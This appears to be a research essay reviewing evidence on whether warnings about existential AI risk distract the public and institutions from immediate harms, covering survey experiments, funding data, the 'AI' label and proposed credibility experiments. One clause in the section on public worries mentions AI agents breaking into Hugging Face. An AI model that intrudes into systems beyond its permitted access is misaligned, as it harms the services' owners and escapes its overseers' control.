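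Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, considered whether the two causes compete for money, people and media attention. She saw little competition for money, because donors such as Elon Musk were unlikely to fund safety work that had no bearing on advanced AI. She also saw little competition for people, because the long-term field was still tiny and attracted researchers with different motives. She did see competition for media attention. Alarmist articles had annoyed many researchers and led some to dismiss the long-term risks, and she would have been happy for journalists to cover present systems instead of superintelligence.

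Krakovna gave no figures. Her point about people has weakened most, because the field is no longer too small to take many researchers from other work. Her point about donors is stronger, though it doesn't cover government budgets, where one minister may have to choose between the two.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim of distraction on the public in three online survey experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants each took part in only one experiment: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

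Each participant in the three main treatment groups saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

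The table gives the effects of reading about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the last column gives P values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
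| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results on immediate harms suggests distraction. It is the largest of the seven, and it narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold after adjustment. The third experiment was bigger and did not reproduce it. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 in that experiment implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. A large distraction effect on ordinary readers therefore looks unlikely, though the paper's title slightly overstates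 what the second experiment supports.

Because participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, ratings don't show which dangers they would prioritize if, like a committee with limited time, they had to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings, which force a choice, in their first two experiments, but their main test of distraction relies on ratings. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

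Some evidence about institutions comes from 2023, when existential risk suddenly became prominent. In October of that year, Joy Buolamwini argued that putting hypothetical dangers above existing harms shifts money and legislators' attention. Her own organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, at least did not lose funding. The Ford Foundation gave it $570,000 for five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Timnit Gebru's institute went from receiving about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Both might have received even more if existential risk had not been under discussion.

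Buolamwini had a better case on attention. Three of the four round tables on risks at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to address present harms. Google searches show no clear pattern. Between the start of 2022 and late 2023, more interest in existential risk coincided with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright, but many other things were changing at the same time.

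This evidence concerns only whether existential warnings distract people from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi also had a group read about immediate harms, but they report in detail only the effects of the existential headlines. Someone who wants to build a reputation on driverless cars would like to know whether stories about crashes make people more or less willing to think about AGI. Baum argued in 2016 that concerns about immediate harms and about AGI support each other because both benefit when AI researchers care more about society, but he was writing about the culture of researchers, not about readers of headlines.

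### What people worry about

Participants in the same experiments thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, even after reading headlines about extinction. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. The samples came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were balanced for ideology and gender but were not random samples of either country. The last one dates from June 2024, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

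Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion from their own tests of campaign messages. They report that concern about AI rises more after messages about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They work for organisations that want to involve the public in AI policy, so they have good reason to find out what works, but also a stake in the answer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI, said that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, more like the oversight of medicines than industry self-regulation.

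These results suggest that the public would be receptive to a domain expert, although people can worry about a subject without trusting those who study it. A voter may be very concerned about AI and jobs and have no opinion about labour economists. People who want AI overseen the way medicines are might trust drug regulators, or might only distrust AI companies. A survey question about trust would have to name particular kinds of expert and what they were advising on, because people might trust a car engineer about cars but not about chatbots.

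### What the word "AI" does

Supporters of the AI effect worry that an expert loses standing when people stop calling her subject AI. An experiment in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tests part of that idea. Participants received the same information about decision-making software, and only the term used for it changed.

In the first study, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model". People associated "artificial intelligence" with more general competence than most of the other terms, including "algorithm" and "automated system", and were more likely to think of it as having human traits.

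The participants then judged how well the software would do 13 tasks compared with a person, on a scale where 3 meant equally well. The label made no significant difference to these ratings, and the largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points. Ratings varied far more by task. Software called "artificial intelligence" scored about 3.7 for identifying faces, 3.2 for spotting dangerous situations while driving, 3.1 for reading X-rays and MRI scans, 3.0 for shopping recommendations, and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans may have hidden an effect of the label, because people may have thought of every label as "not a human".

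The second study measured trust and perceived fairness among 622 people. They read about a system that either assigned a worker called Chris a machine part to check or evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Each description used one of six terms for the system, and a further group read about a human manager instead. People trusted "an algorithm", "a robot" or "a sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and thought the algorithm and the statistical model were fairer. Strictly, those differences apply only to the evaluation of Chris's calls, because of how Langer and colleagues set up their calculation. When the task was assigning him a part, the statistical model was rated worst.

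So the AI label made software sound more capable in general and less trustworthy in at least one job. If the same holds for people, a driverless-car expert who loses the label might seem less impressive but somewhat more trustworthy. That is a big assumption, since nobody in the study rated an expert. The second study also divided its participants into 14 groups of about 44 people, which is few for comparing one label with another. Most of the participants were British members of the public who answered before ChatGPT existed, and "artificial intelligence" probably brings different things to mind now.

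### A direct test of the credibility argument

Participants in the experiments above were not asked to judge an expert. A direct test would show everyone the same short statement about general AI, for example that companies should let outsiders test a model before release, and vary only the description of the speaker. Some participants would read that she had made driverless cars safer, others that she studied general-purpose models, and others that she had made bridges safer. The bridge engineer would be a control, because people may respect any successful engineer. If participants found the car engineer no more credible than the bridge engineer, her work on a narrow AI application would have added nothing to her credibility.

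Half the participants should read a statement about car safety instead. If the car engineer scores 0.6 points higher than the bridge engineer when the subject is cars and 0.2 points higher when it is general AI, about a third of her advantage carries over. The experiment could also describe her work as "AI" to some participants and "vehicle software" to others, to test whether the label affects her standing. Another version could say that she exposed a dangerous fault instead of fixing one, since the people in the case histories mostly became known by exposing problems.

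A difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two speakers would take about 400 people per group to detect reliably. Testing whether one speaker's advantage shrinks from one subject to the other would take about 800 people in each of four groups. An online panel could easily supply that many members of the public, but the public doesn't choose who advises a senator. Legislative staff would be better participants but far harder to recruit.

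Another possibility is for a real expert who has worked on both cars and general models to write to legislators' offices, offering each a briefing on general AI. Half the letters would truthfully describe her work on cars and half her work on models, and the researchers would compare the replies. With the 535 offices in Congress and a reply rate of about 20%, the test could reliably detect only a gap of about ten percentage points. Using the 7,000 or more state legislators in the United States would lower that to about three points. The expert would have to give the briefings she had offered, which is a lot of work, but the researchers could then count how many offices asked her back.
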